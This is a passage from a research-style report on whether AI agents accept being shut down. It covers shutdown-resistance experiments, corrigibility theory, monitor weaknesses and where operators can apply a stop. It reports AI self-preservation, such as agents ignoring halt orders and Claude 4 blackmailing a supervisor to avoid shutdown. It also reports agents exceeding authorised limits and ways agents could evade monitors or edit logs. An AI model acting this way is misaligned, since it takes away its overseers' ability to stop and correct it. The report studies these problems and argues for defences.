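| Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. On average, they ran about two and a half more commands after the halt, roughly the rest of the job. When the halt was in the conversation, they tended to finish the job, write the summary and then mention that someone had asked them to stop.

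Ignoring an order in tool output isn't obviously a fault, because an intruder can write there too. Biyani and colleagues counted it as a failure when models obeyed orders planted in files. But a cautious agent would presumably tell its operator about a suspicious order, and none of these agents did. The other 20 runs are much harder to excuse, because the order came through the channel for instructions and the agent's own report showed that it had registered the order.

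These results don't hold for every model. When Munirathinam put the halt in the tool output again, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. On a simulated task with six models, agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100. A program that scanned the tool output for the halt and ended the agent's loop necessarily stopped all 120 of its runs, because it didn't leave the decision to the model.

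Munirathinam attributes the failures to a drive to complete the task, but another experiment in the study suggests that this explanation is incomplete. When the server showed a notice at login telling AI agents to disconnect, GPT-4o-mini did so in 20 of 20 runs, even though disconnecting also meant abandoning the task. If the model put finishing first, it should have ignored the notice too. A model that has already issued several commands may instead tend to continue the pattern in its own history. The notice and the halt were worded differently, so the comparison is rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, did worse at login, disconnecting in only 11 of 20 runs but stopping mid-task in 16, so compliance with one kind of stop is evidently a poor guide to compliance with another.

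### How current models respond

Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Biyani and colleagues' test of seven current models is the best evidence on whether the problem has gone away. Besides running the two benchmarks, they inserted shutdown orders into 50 recorded sessions of real developers working with an AI agent, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 1.4% of the tests based on these sessions.

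Failure rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3% of tests in any of the three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model with public weights, failed in 11.7% of the command-line tests and 18.2% of the developer sessions in which the order was simply to stop now and not continue.

These figures are far better than those from the original maths test, but part of the improvement probably comes from the change in test design. Biyani and colleagues gave each model a defined reply for stopping and a way to check the operator's signature, which removes much of the ambiguity that Rajamanoharan and Nanda identified. In runs without the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on the command-line tasks was 47.5%.

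A separate model sorted the reasons that the tested models gave for carrying on:

| Stated reason | Programming benchmark | Command-line benchmark | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request seems suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| Task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| Nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| Agrees to stop, but returns "postpone" | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| No reason given | 52% | 24% | 9% |

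The remaining failures fell into smaller categories. The reason a model states isn't necessarily the cause, and models gave no reason for more than half the failures on the programming benchmark. Still, both task completion and misreading appear among the failures. Some models agreed to stop and then chose the wrong reply, which looks like confusion about the protocol. In another case, the order told Kimi K3 that it had used 95% of its token budget and must terminate immediately. Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to apply the fix "before running out of budget".

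Misreading can't account for everything. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the software had confirmed that the order was genuine.

The effect of the order's timing also suggests more than one cause. On the programming benchmark, the failure rate rose from 0.3% for orders early in the recorded session to 1.2% for late ones, and models more often replied that they had nearly finished. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% for early orders to 2.9% for late ones, mostly because it called fewer of the late orders suspicious. An operator might reduce Qwen's failures by making the signature check compulsory, but that would do little for a model that puts off a confirmed order because its fix is almost ready.

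Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether an agent would talk its operator out of sending the stop order. Such an agent would score as fully compliant. They also note that the models' goals all came from the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about goals acquired in training.

Developers have also tested related behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped on request in Biyani and colleagues' tests, so a test of whether a model respects limits under pressure to finish can't replace a test of whether it stops, though the two behaviours seem closely related. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that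 an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on whether the model recognises tests.

### Tests that look like tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. Researchers usually worry that it makes a model look safer than it is. In shutdown tests it can also make a model look less safe, because a model that takes the shutdown warning for a puzzle may try to solve it. Gemini's reasoning in the maths test suggests that this happened. Knowing that a model recognised the test therefore doesn't tell us whether the measured rate of resistance is too low or too high.

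Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's belief that it is being tested, seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 looked for it in the model's internal activity as well as its text. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the auditors found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These were general audits of behaviour, not shutdown tests. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers earlier models, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

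Biyani and colleagues tried to measure how recognisable their tests were by asking two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The benchmark transcripts scored above 0.9 even before the shutdown order appeared. The developer sessions averaged 0.43 before the order and 0.79 with it. Transcripts of real use averaged 0.81 from the same models, so the developer sessions looked no more like tests than real work did.

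If models were hiding a great deal of resistance when they recognised a test, failures might be much more common in the less recognisable sessions. The failure rate in those sessions was 1.4%, between the rates on the two benchmarks. This is mildly reassuring, but the three settings also differed in software and scoring, and most of the models tested were newer than the judges and might have noticed cues that the judges missed.

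*The Law of Stop* adds a more basic limitation, which is that nobody publishes how often operators order deployed agents to stop and how often the agents carry on. Companies that run agents could collect these figures from ordinary logs, and an agent doing ordinary work has less reason than one in an experiment to treat an order as a test.

### Telling the explanations apart

Self-preservation has the least direct support so far, but two other lines of research bear on it. One is the 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 read fictional emails about its planned shutdown. The emails also revealed that the supervisor was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose it unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a variant, the researchers removed the conflict of goals and told the models that their replacement would pursue the same aims. Most models still resorted to blackmail,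 which is hard to explain by an unfinished task. But some of the models' reasoning included doubts that the replacement really had the same aims, and some included arguments that the shutdown would harm the company, so the researchers suspected a mixture of causes.

The other line of research is harder to explain as self-preservation. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggest that the models may reproduce a human pattern of protecting others, which they learned from human writing. If so, some apparent self-preservation might also come from human writing, with the model continuing a familiar kind of story about a machine that faces being switched off. The behaviour would be just as dangerous in practice, but it should depend heavily on how dramatic the scenario is, and a routine order to stop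 a database job might never trigger it.

The three explanations predict different responses when an experimenter changes the conditions:

| Change | If the task comes first | If the model misread the order | If the model preserves itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Resistance disappears | Depends on the wording | Resistance remains |
| The order is signed and its priority is clear | Some resistance may remain | Resistance disappears | Some resistance may remain |
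| Another agent will finish the job | Resistance falls | Little change | Resistance remains |
| Shutdown is permanent instead of a pause, with the job lost either way | Little change | Little change | Resistance rises |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the first change, and the models complied every time. Biyani and colleagues tested much of the second and found that most but not all of the resistance disappeared. These results favour task completion and misreading as explanations, at least for goals that come from the prompt.

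A sharper test would combine the last two changes, so that staying in operation would harm the agent's task. Experimenters would tell the records agent that it has been scrambling addresses, that a working replacement is ready, and that the operator will permanently delete the old agent. An agent that puts the records first should stop, because continuing would damage them further, while one that puts its own survival first should try to keep running. The instructions would have to leave some room for resistance, unlike the clarified ones in the DeepMind study, and the scenario would have to look like ordinary work.

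It would also need many runs. If the true rates of resistance were 1% when the operator only pauses the agent and 2% when the operator deletes it, researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs of each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is feasible for a short scenario, and Biyani and colleagues ran many more tests than that in total.

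Goals that come from training need a separate experiment, and Biyani and colleagues propose testing models deliberately trained to have harmful goals. If such a model stops as readily as an ordinary one when it gets a clear, signed order, then clear orders are a stronger safeguard than the theory suggests. If it carries on, better wording won't fix the problem, and the operator will need a way to stop the model without its cooperation.

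## Designing agents that accept being shut down

If developers could build agents with no reason to resist being stopped, operators would less often need to stop them by external force. Researchers have worked on this for more than a decade, first by proving results about idealised agents and more recently by training real ones. Frontier developers, by contrast, mostly write down how a model should respond to a stop and train it to comply.

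### What an acceptable agent does

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the goal as a corrigible agent, which lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent repairs it or at least reports it. Any agents it creates are also corrigible.

That is a lot to ask, so much of the later work concentrates on the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives Elliott Thornley's shorter version, in which an agent should:

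1. shut down when someone presses the button
2. neither stop people from pressing it nor get them to press it
3. otherwise do its work competently

Without the third requirement, a program that does nothing would pass. The second requirement covers causing the shutdown button to be pressed, because an agent with a reason to be off could do something alarming to get people to press it. Thorstad drops this part because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it.

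Soares and colleagues argue that penalising an agent for resisting shutdown or deceiving its programmers leaves its original incentive to do so in place. If an agent gains by misleading its programmers but is penalised for a list of deceptive acts, it gains most by finding a way to mislead them that isn't on the list. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster because its heating coil burns the bread. They wanted an agent that had no such incentive.

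### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, watching an AI system. He proposed making the system indifferent to the explosion, because otherwise it would have a reason to seize the detonator.

Utility measures how well an outcome meets an agent's goals. Suppose the records agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button. If shutdown has a utility of 4, the agent gains by preventing a press, and if it has a utility of 15, the agent gains by causing one. At exactly 10, the agent has no incentive to do either, but the required value changes whenever the job goes better or worse than expected.

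Utility indifference therefore recalculates the value of shutdown as the agent goes along. In Soares and colleagues' version, U_N scores the agent's normal work, U_S scores how properly it shuts down, and a is the action it takes before it knows whether anyone will press the button:

If nobody presses: U = U_N

If someone presses: U = U_S + f(a)

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E is the expected value and f(a) is the compensation. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can no longer change f(a), so it maximises U_S by shutting down. Beforehand, it expects the same total with or without a press, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

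Unfortunately, the records agent won't give up anything to keep its off switch working either. Suppose it is about to start some sub-agents. Making them obey stop orders takes slightly longer, which lowers the value of the normal work from 10 to 9.9. If someone presses the button and the sub-agents keep running, U_S is −1,000.

| Sub-agents | Total if nobody presses | U_S if someone presses | Compensation | Total if someone presses |
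|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore stop orders | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |
| Obey stop orders | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The compensation cancels the penalty, so the agent gains 0.1 by choosing sub-agents that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice no matter how small the gain is or how bad the resulting shutdown is.

They also found that the agent may "manage the news". In their example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the expected value without a press is 10. The compensation raises the value with a press to 10 as well. It therefore expects 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm. By the same logic, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads.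 On the records job, such an agent might arrange to shut down whenever the copying went badly, which would look like a safety feature. It would also have a reason to disable any check that might stop it when the copying was going well.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. The neglected off switch seemed harder to fix, because it results from the compensation that is the method's central idea. They write that Armstrong's own version avoids that flaw but makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad bets.

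### Giving the agent a reason to ask

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, describes an agent that is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The agent is considering an action. It can act immediately, before the person can intervene; it can switch itself off; or it can propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off.

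Suppose the agent gives the action an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If e is the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, the other two options are worth:

Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Waiting: 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

If the person never errs, waiting is worth 8 to the agent, twice as much as acting. If the person errs with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than the 4 from acting as long as e is below one third. The agent keeps its off switch because the person's decision contains information the agent lacks.

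An agent that is certain of its goal expects to learn nothing from a person's decision to stop it. If it is sure that an action is worth +10, it expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from waiting for approval, where e is the probability that the person wrongly stops the action. Waiting is therefore worse unless the person never errs. This holds even if the agent's certainty is mistaken. A records agent that was wrongly certain it had copied every address correctly would expect only losses from letting an employee interfere.

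An agent also has less incentive to wait as it gets better at its job. If the chance of harm falls from 20% to 2%, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so the agent waits only for people who err less than about 4% of the time. Often this is reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a usually reliable agent to overrule its operator in the rare case where the operator is right.

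Designers could make the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that this strengthens the agent's incentive to wait but makes it less valuable, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. If there were other sources, the agent might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

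The philosopher Sven Neth raised two objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). The first is that an agent might not value learning. Agents that maximise expected value never lose by getting free information, but agents with other decision rules can. For example, an agent that cared only about its chance of getting the full +10 would act at once, because waiting for a person who errs 1% of the time lowers that chance from 80% to 79.2%. The second is that even an agent that values learning might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

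A defender can answer the first objection by requiring agents to maximise expected value. This works in theory, but developers don't write decision rules into language models, so training would have to produce this one. The calculation with e partly answers the second objection by showing that the agent can still gain by waiting for a fallible person. However, the gain is no longer guaranteed and depends on a threshold. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the underlying assumption that the person knows what the action is worth and the robot doesn't. This assumption doesn't hold in the records case, where the employee didn't know that anything was wrong for the first 20,000 records.

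### Thornley's theorem and the obedient dog

Hadfield-Menell's agent has to believe that the operator knows something useful. Thornley asked what happens with agents in general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or do something that makes a press less or more likely.

Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in fairly standard ways. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and adding other options doesn't reverse a preference. It prefers better outcomes to be more probable, and it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. The most contested assumption is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the shutdown button but not about the tampering itself.

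Under these conditions, an agent will reliably act to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and to cause the press if it prefers the outcome of shutdown. Suppose staying on is worth 10, shutdown is worth 6, and the chance of a press is 50%. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 8, while cutting the chance of a press to 20% raises the expected value to 9.2. Armstrong used compensation to try to solve a similar problem, in which an agent leaves the button alone only if it values the two outcomes equally.

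Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that picks something up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. A request can change what the agent prefers, as well as being evidence of danger. An agent that cares about people's wishes will view tampering with a button differently after someone has said to stop, and so it violates Thornley's assumption about tampering.

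This is a good reply once someone has made a request, but it helps less before then. While setting up a job, an agent that expects to be more useful if it stays on might restrict who can reach the stop button, hours before anyone has noticed a problem or made a request. Thornley also doubts that developers can reliably train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad answers that this doubt matters only if agents are otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to desist. That may be right about catastrophes, but operators need the aversion to hold in much milder cases too.

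### Agents with no view on how long they run

Thornley's own solution drops a different assumption, that the agent has complete preferences. This means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that the theorems predicting trouble all assume complete preferences. The slightest improvement to either outcome breaks an exact tie.

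A person can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after one of the options is improved. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. The customer would always take mint with chocolate chips over mint without, yet may still choose at random between pistachio and mint with chips. Preference here refers only to behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

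Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters from its start to its shutdown. Such an agent always picks the better of two trajectories that end at the same time. If they end at different times, it picks at random, no matter how much better one of them is.

Thornley proves that POST, together with conditions that any competent agent should meet, makes an agent neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift the chances between an earlier shutdown and a later one. Thornley compares this to an ice-cream shop that picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to bribe the server to bias the wheel. Agents in the real world also choose between sets of chances, never between definite times of shutdown, because resisting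 may make an early shutdown unlikely but can't make it impossible. This is Thornley's answer to the objection that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown, which would make it useless.

The proposal is meant to work even for an agent with bad goals. In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown would use up one paperclip's worth of resources:

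| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives a higher average number of paperclips. A neutral agent ignores the probability of each run length and compares the number of paperclips it would make at each one. Resisting yields one fewer paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent allows the shutdown.

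Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always uses time and computing power that the agent could spend on its task. Accidents are an exception. The paperclip agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because the site is convenient, and Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down. Sub-agents are another concern. An agent that copies itself passes on its neutrality, but the records agent could just as easily delegate work to another company's model that was not trained to be neutral.

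### Training an agent to choose at random

The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), has an agent play the same small game many times in a row. The agent collects coins on a grid until shutdown and can step on a button that delays the shutdown. On run i of the series, collecting coins worth c earns:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and Cullen and colleagues set it to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. In the third run, choosing the short length again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the long one multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

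The agent can't simply take turns because it has no memory of earlier runs. The best it can do is choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proved that any policy that maximises this reward gets the highest possible score on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

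Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

L is the length of the run and C is the value of the coins. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices across run lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for a 50–50 split, 0.72 for 80–20 and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

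Each of the first agents learned a single grid. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural-network agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of designs they had never seen. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for Neutrality and 0.64 to 0.67 for Usefulness, while DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.74. The higher Usefulness was a surprise, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

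Language models are a harder test, partly because they are bad at acting randomly. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models asked to write a multiple-choice question were heavily biased towards the letter C. Cullen and colleagues' first paper reported nearly perfect Neutrality for a language model, but they later found that the order of the options had partly driven their results. An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaced those results with tests on four small open models, using shuffled options and reasoning before each answer. DReST models scored 0.65 to 0.88 for Neutrality, where an even split would have scored about 0.90 because of the small number of answers per question. Models trained on the same questions with an ordinary reward scored no more than 0.06. All the models scored at least 0.99 for Usefulness.

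To test whether this also makes a model less likely to interfere with its shutdown, the researchers gave the models choices they hadn't been trained on. In one, a model was summarising a legal case. Its brief would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, and shutdown had a 35% chance of coming late. The model could write a script that raised this chance to 75%, but the extra work would lower the score by 2 in either case. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that simply maximises expected score writes it. A neutral agent refuses, because the script makes the brief worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

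The DReST models gave something up to influence their shutdown in 66% to 93% of answers, compared with 86% to 98% for models trained with the ordinary reward. On questions where they gained very little by influencing it, the rates were 45% to 73% and 71% to 93%. Two of the DReST models fell below 50%, so the training did more than add noise, which would only have pulled the rates towards 50%. But a fully neutral model would never give anything up to influence its shutdown, and the DReST models usually did. They were also answering written questions rather than controlling anything, so DReST is still a long way from a working safeguard.

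### What neutrality costs

Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 3. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets 3, while a neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages 2. Both get the maximum Usefulness score of 1, because each collects every coin available in the run it chose. Even if the long run yielded 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time.

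Thorstad argues that neutrality carries a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He compares a neutral agent to a person who reasons that not paying taxes will leave them richer whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores how its choices affect how long it can keep working, though working longer often lets it do more good.

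Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Their answer relies on Thornley's claim that a deployed agent never chooses a job of definite length, so it won't choose at random between short jobs and long ones. On this view, the agent will act like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying, but who can still save money and plan for next year. The researchers have not yet tested this but say they will.

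The answer deals with the coins but not with all of Thorstad's objection, as one of Thornley's own examples shows. An agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down before it earns another $100. Or it can steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down before it earns the other $100. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft about $3. The neutral agent steals, because theft pays a dollar more whenever shutdown comes. Thornley replies that the operator can shut the agent down, since it won't resist, and retrain it not to steal. That is acceptable if the operator can tolerate the first theft. On the records job, where a single bad action might delete customers' data, the company would want the agent to have learned about deletion beforehand.

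### Rules that developers write for their models

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models tells them not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including people's ability to pause, retrain or shut down a model. Claude may object openly but may not resist by lying or sabotage, and for now it should put not undermining oversight above its broader ethical judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to adopt goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or evading shutdown. These rules resemble Soares and colleagues' first two requirements but are written in ordinary language instead of as utility functions.

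A rule has no effect until training connects it to behaviour. Anthropic has described using models to turn the constitution into training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI has described deliberative alignment, which first trains a model on examples that reason from the text of a rule to an answer. It then uses reinforcement learning, with another model that can read the rules scoring the answers. Putting a rule in the prompt is a much weaker measure, as the maths test in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* showed.

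The results so far are fairly good, judging by how reliably GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stopped in Biyani and colleagues' main tests. We don't know how much the rules contributed, because finding out would require training the same model with and without them. The models may also have stopped because they had become better at following instructions in general.

Written rules leave the model to interpret hard cases, such as whether an order is "legitimate". Fable 5 failed to comply far more often when it had no way to check the sender, and a model can disobey an order of uncertain legitimacy without breaking the rules as it interprets them. The word "undermine" also needs interpretation. Thornley notes that an agent is resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids one by doing good work. The records agent falls between these cases when it reports good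 progress just as the employee is deciding whether to stop it. The report might be honest, or the agent might have learned that such reports keep jobs running.

A developer's rules also cover only its own models. Anyone who has a model's weights can train the rule out again.

### Two rival proposals and a comparison

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), whose agents passed the harder version of the off-switch grid, changes the goal an agent learns. As *Towards Shutdownable Agents* summarises it, the method trains agents to act as if they could refuse any shutdown request without penalty, but to accept the request when it comes. An agent that plans as if it could refuse has no reason to prevent requests beforehand. It probably also has little reason to prepare for them, a weakness it would share with Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible robots.

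*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down. People control the shutdown button, and the agent does useful work to get them to press it. One advantage is that the goal acts as a tripwire, because an agent that escaped human control would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that such an agent may find it quicker to alarm people into shutting it down than to work for them. An agent that manages records, for example, could scramble addresses on purpose. The proposal's defenders think this problem is less serious than it looks.

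| Approach | What has to be true | Main cost or weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Designers can express both goals as numbers and calculate the compensation | The agent neglects its off switch | Proofs for a three-step model |
| Off-switch game | The agent stays uncertain and people judge well enough | Too much uncertainty makes the agent less valuable | Proofs and calculations for a single decision |
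| POST and DReST | Random choice in training leads to neutrality in real work | The agent risks early shutdown for small gains | Gridworlds and written questions to four small language models |
| Corrigibility transformation | The modified goal carries over to new situations | Probably little preparation for a stop | Gridworlds |
| Shutdown-seeking | People control the button and don't give in to provocation | The agent may cause harm to get itself stopped | Philosophical argument |
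| Written rules | Training instils the rule and the model recognises a valid order | Hard cases depend on interpretation | Low failure rates in some current models, with the cause unclear |

Developers can combine these approaches. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case an agent neither shares people's goals nor is reliably averse to resisting them. The case for adding it is that software can measure the length of a run exactly, whereas someone has to judge whether a model has undermined oversight. DReST can therefore reward the right behaviour more accurately than a written rule can, and it gives the agent something simpler to learn. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether this accuracy and simplicity make neutrality hold up better in unfamiliar situations. Until they do, developers have little reason to accept the loss of performance in a commercial model.

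Every approach in the table also needs a definition of shutting down. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is ordered to shut down while constructing a building. If it lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it must first take down whatever it has built, part of it has to keep running for hours or days, and an agent could always excuse a delay by claiming that it was still cleaning up. The records agent faces the same choice when the firewall is open, and even if it is perfectly willing to shut down, it still needs to know whether to stop at once or clean up first.

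## Where a stop can be applied, from one request to the power supply

An operator who can't rely on an agent's cooperation has to take away something the agent needs, such as its passwords, the model it calls, the chips that run the model or the electricity. Feldgoise and colleagues call these intervention levels. Each level has an owner with the technical means to carry out a stop. That owner may be neither the system's developer nor its user. In the records case, for example, a separate company may run the building that houses the chips.

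A stop at any level can also be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or thousands, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive stop that will end the incident. That requires knowing where the incident comes from, who owns the mechanism for stopping it, how to reach them and how to check that the stop worked.

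The speeds in this table are rough estimates for owners who have prepared.

| Level | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request or session | Operator or deployer | Under a second if automatic | Almost nothing | Sub-agents and commands already sent |
| Credentials and tools | Operator's IT staff | Seconds to minutes | Programs that share the credentials | Passwords nobody knows the agent has |
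| User account | Deployer or model provider | Minutes | The customer's other jobs | Agents on other accounts |
| Model service | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Every customer's work on that model | Copies on other people's hardware |
| Chip | Data centre operator, or the issuer of a hardware licence | Seconds by hand, up to the licence's full term otherwise | Other jobs on the chip | Copies on other chips |
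| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes, or much longer if a court has to order it | Every tenant's work | Copies in other buildings |
| Network | Internet and hosting companies | Minutes for one address, longer for every path | Other users of the connection | The agent itself, running offline |
| Electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | No quick legal route in the US | Everything without backup power | Everything with it |

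### From one request to the whole model service

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

A complete stop has to end the records agent's loop, revoke its passwords and cancel its tokens. If the IT department only kills the loop, a sub-agent may still hold the database password. Revoking the password alone may leave the agent connected, because many services check a password once and then issue a token that remains valid for an hour or more.

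An operator can't revoke a credential it doesn't know about. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents that used other organisations' publicly exposed credentials in the attack. A gateway that carries all of an agent's tool calls is a better place for the stop, because it can block the agent whatever credentials the agent has found. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the example of a financial agent that misroutes transactions. The kill switch blocks all the agent's access to other software until staff restore the last configuration known to work.

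Suspending an account also stops the customer's other jobs, and a malicious user may open a new account. Withdrawing the model covers every account but affects everyone who uses it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale. Lawfare reports that the order also cut off institutions in allied countries and that the government later reversed it. The order called for a partial stop, but Anthropic had no mechanism for one. Companies need to build narrow stops in advance because they can't add them during an incident.

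### Keeping the mechanism out of the agent's reach

The records agent holds an administrator's password, so it can shut down a stop program that runs on the same machine. It might even do so by accident, closing the program as an unnecessary process to free some memory. The stop mechanism should therefore run on a separate machine, under an account that the agent's password doesn't control. It should also act on the agent's processes and connections rather than send the agent a message, as Munirathinam's external program did when it stopped all 120 of its runs.

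The information that triggers a stop needs the same protection. An agent that can edit its own logs can hide the evidence that would prompt its operator to stop it, so the gateway should keep a separate record of the tool calls that pass through it.

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. The company has since reconfigured its network boundaries so that an agent can't reach the internet or internal networks by taking over a single workload, SecurityWeek reports.

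Independence is harder to achieve when the monitor is also an AI model. According to Axios, a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. If it had an independent one-in-three chance of catching an attack on each try, fewer than one of the 40 would be expected to escape all ten times. The misses were evidently systematic, so running the same monitor again would add little.

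Waiting for human review also delays a stop. Under OpenAI's new procedures, monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Staff must then pause the training run or evaluation unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause could therefore come an hour after detection. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

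### Keeping outsiders away from the switch

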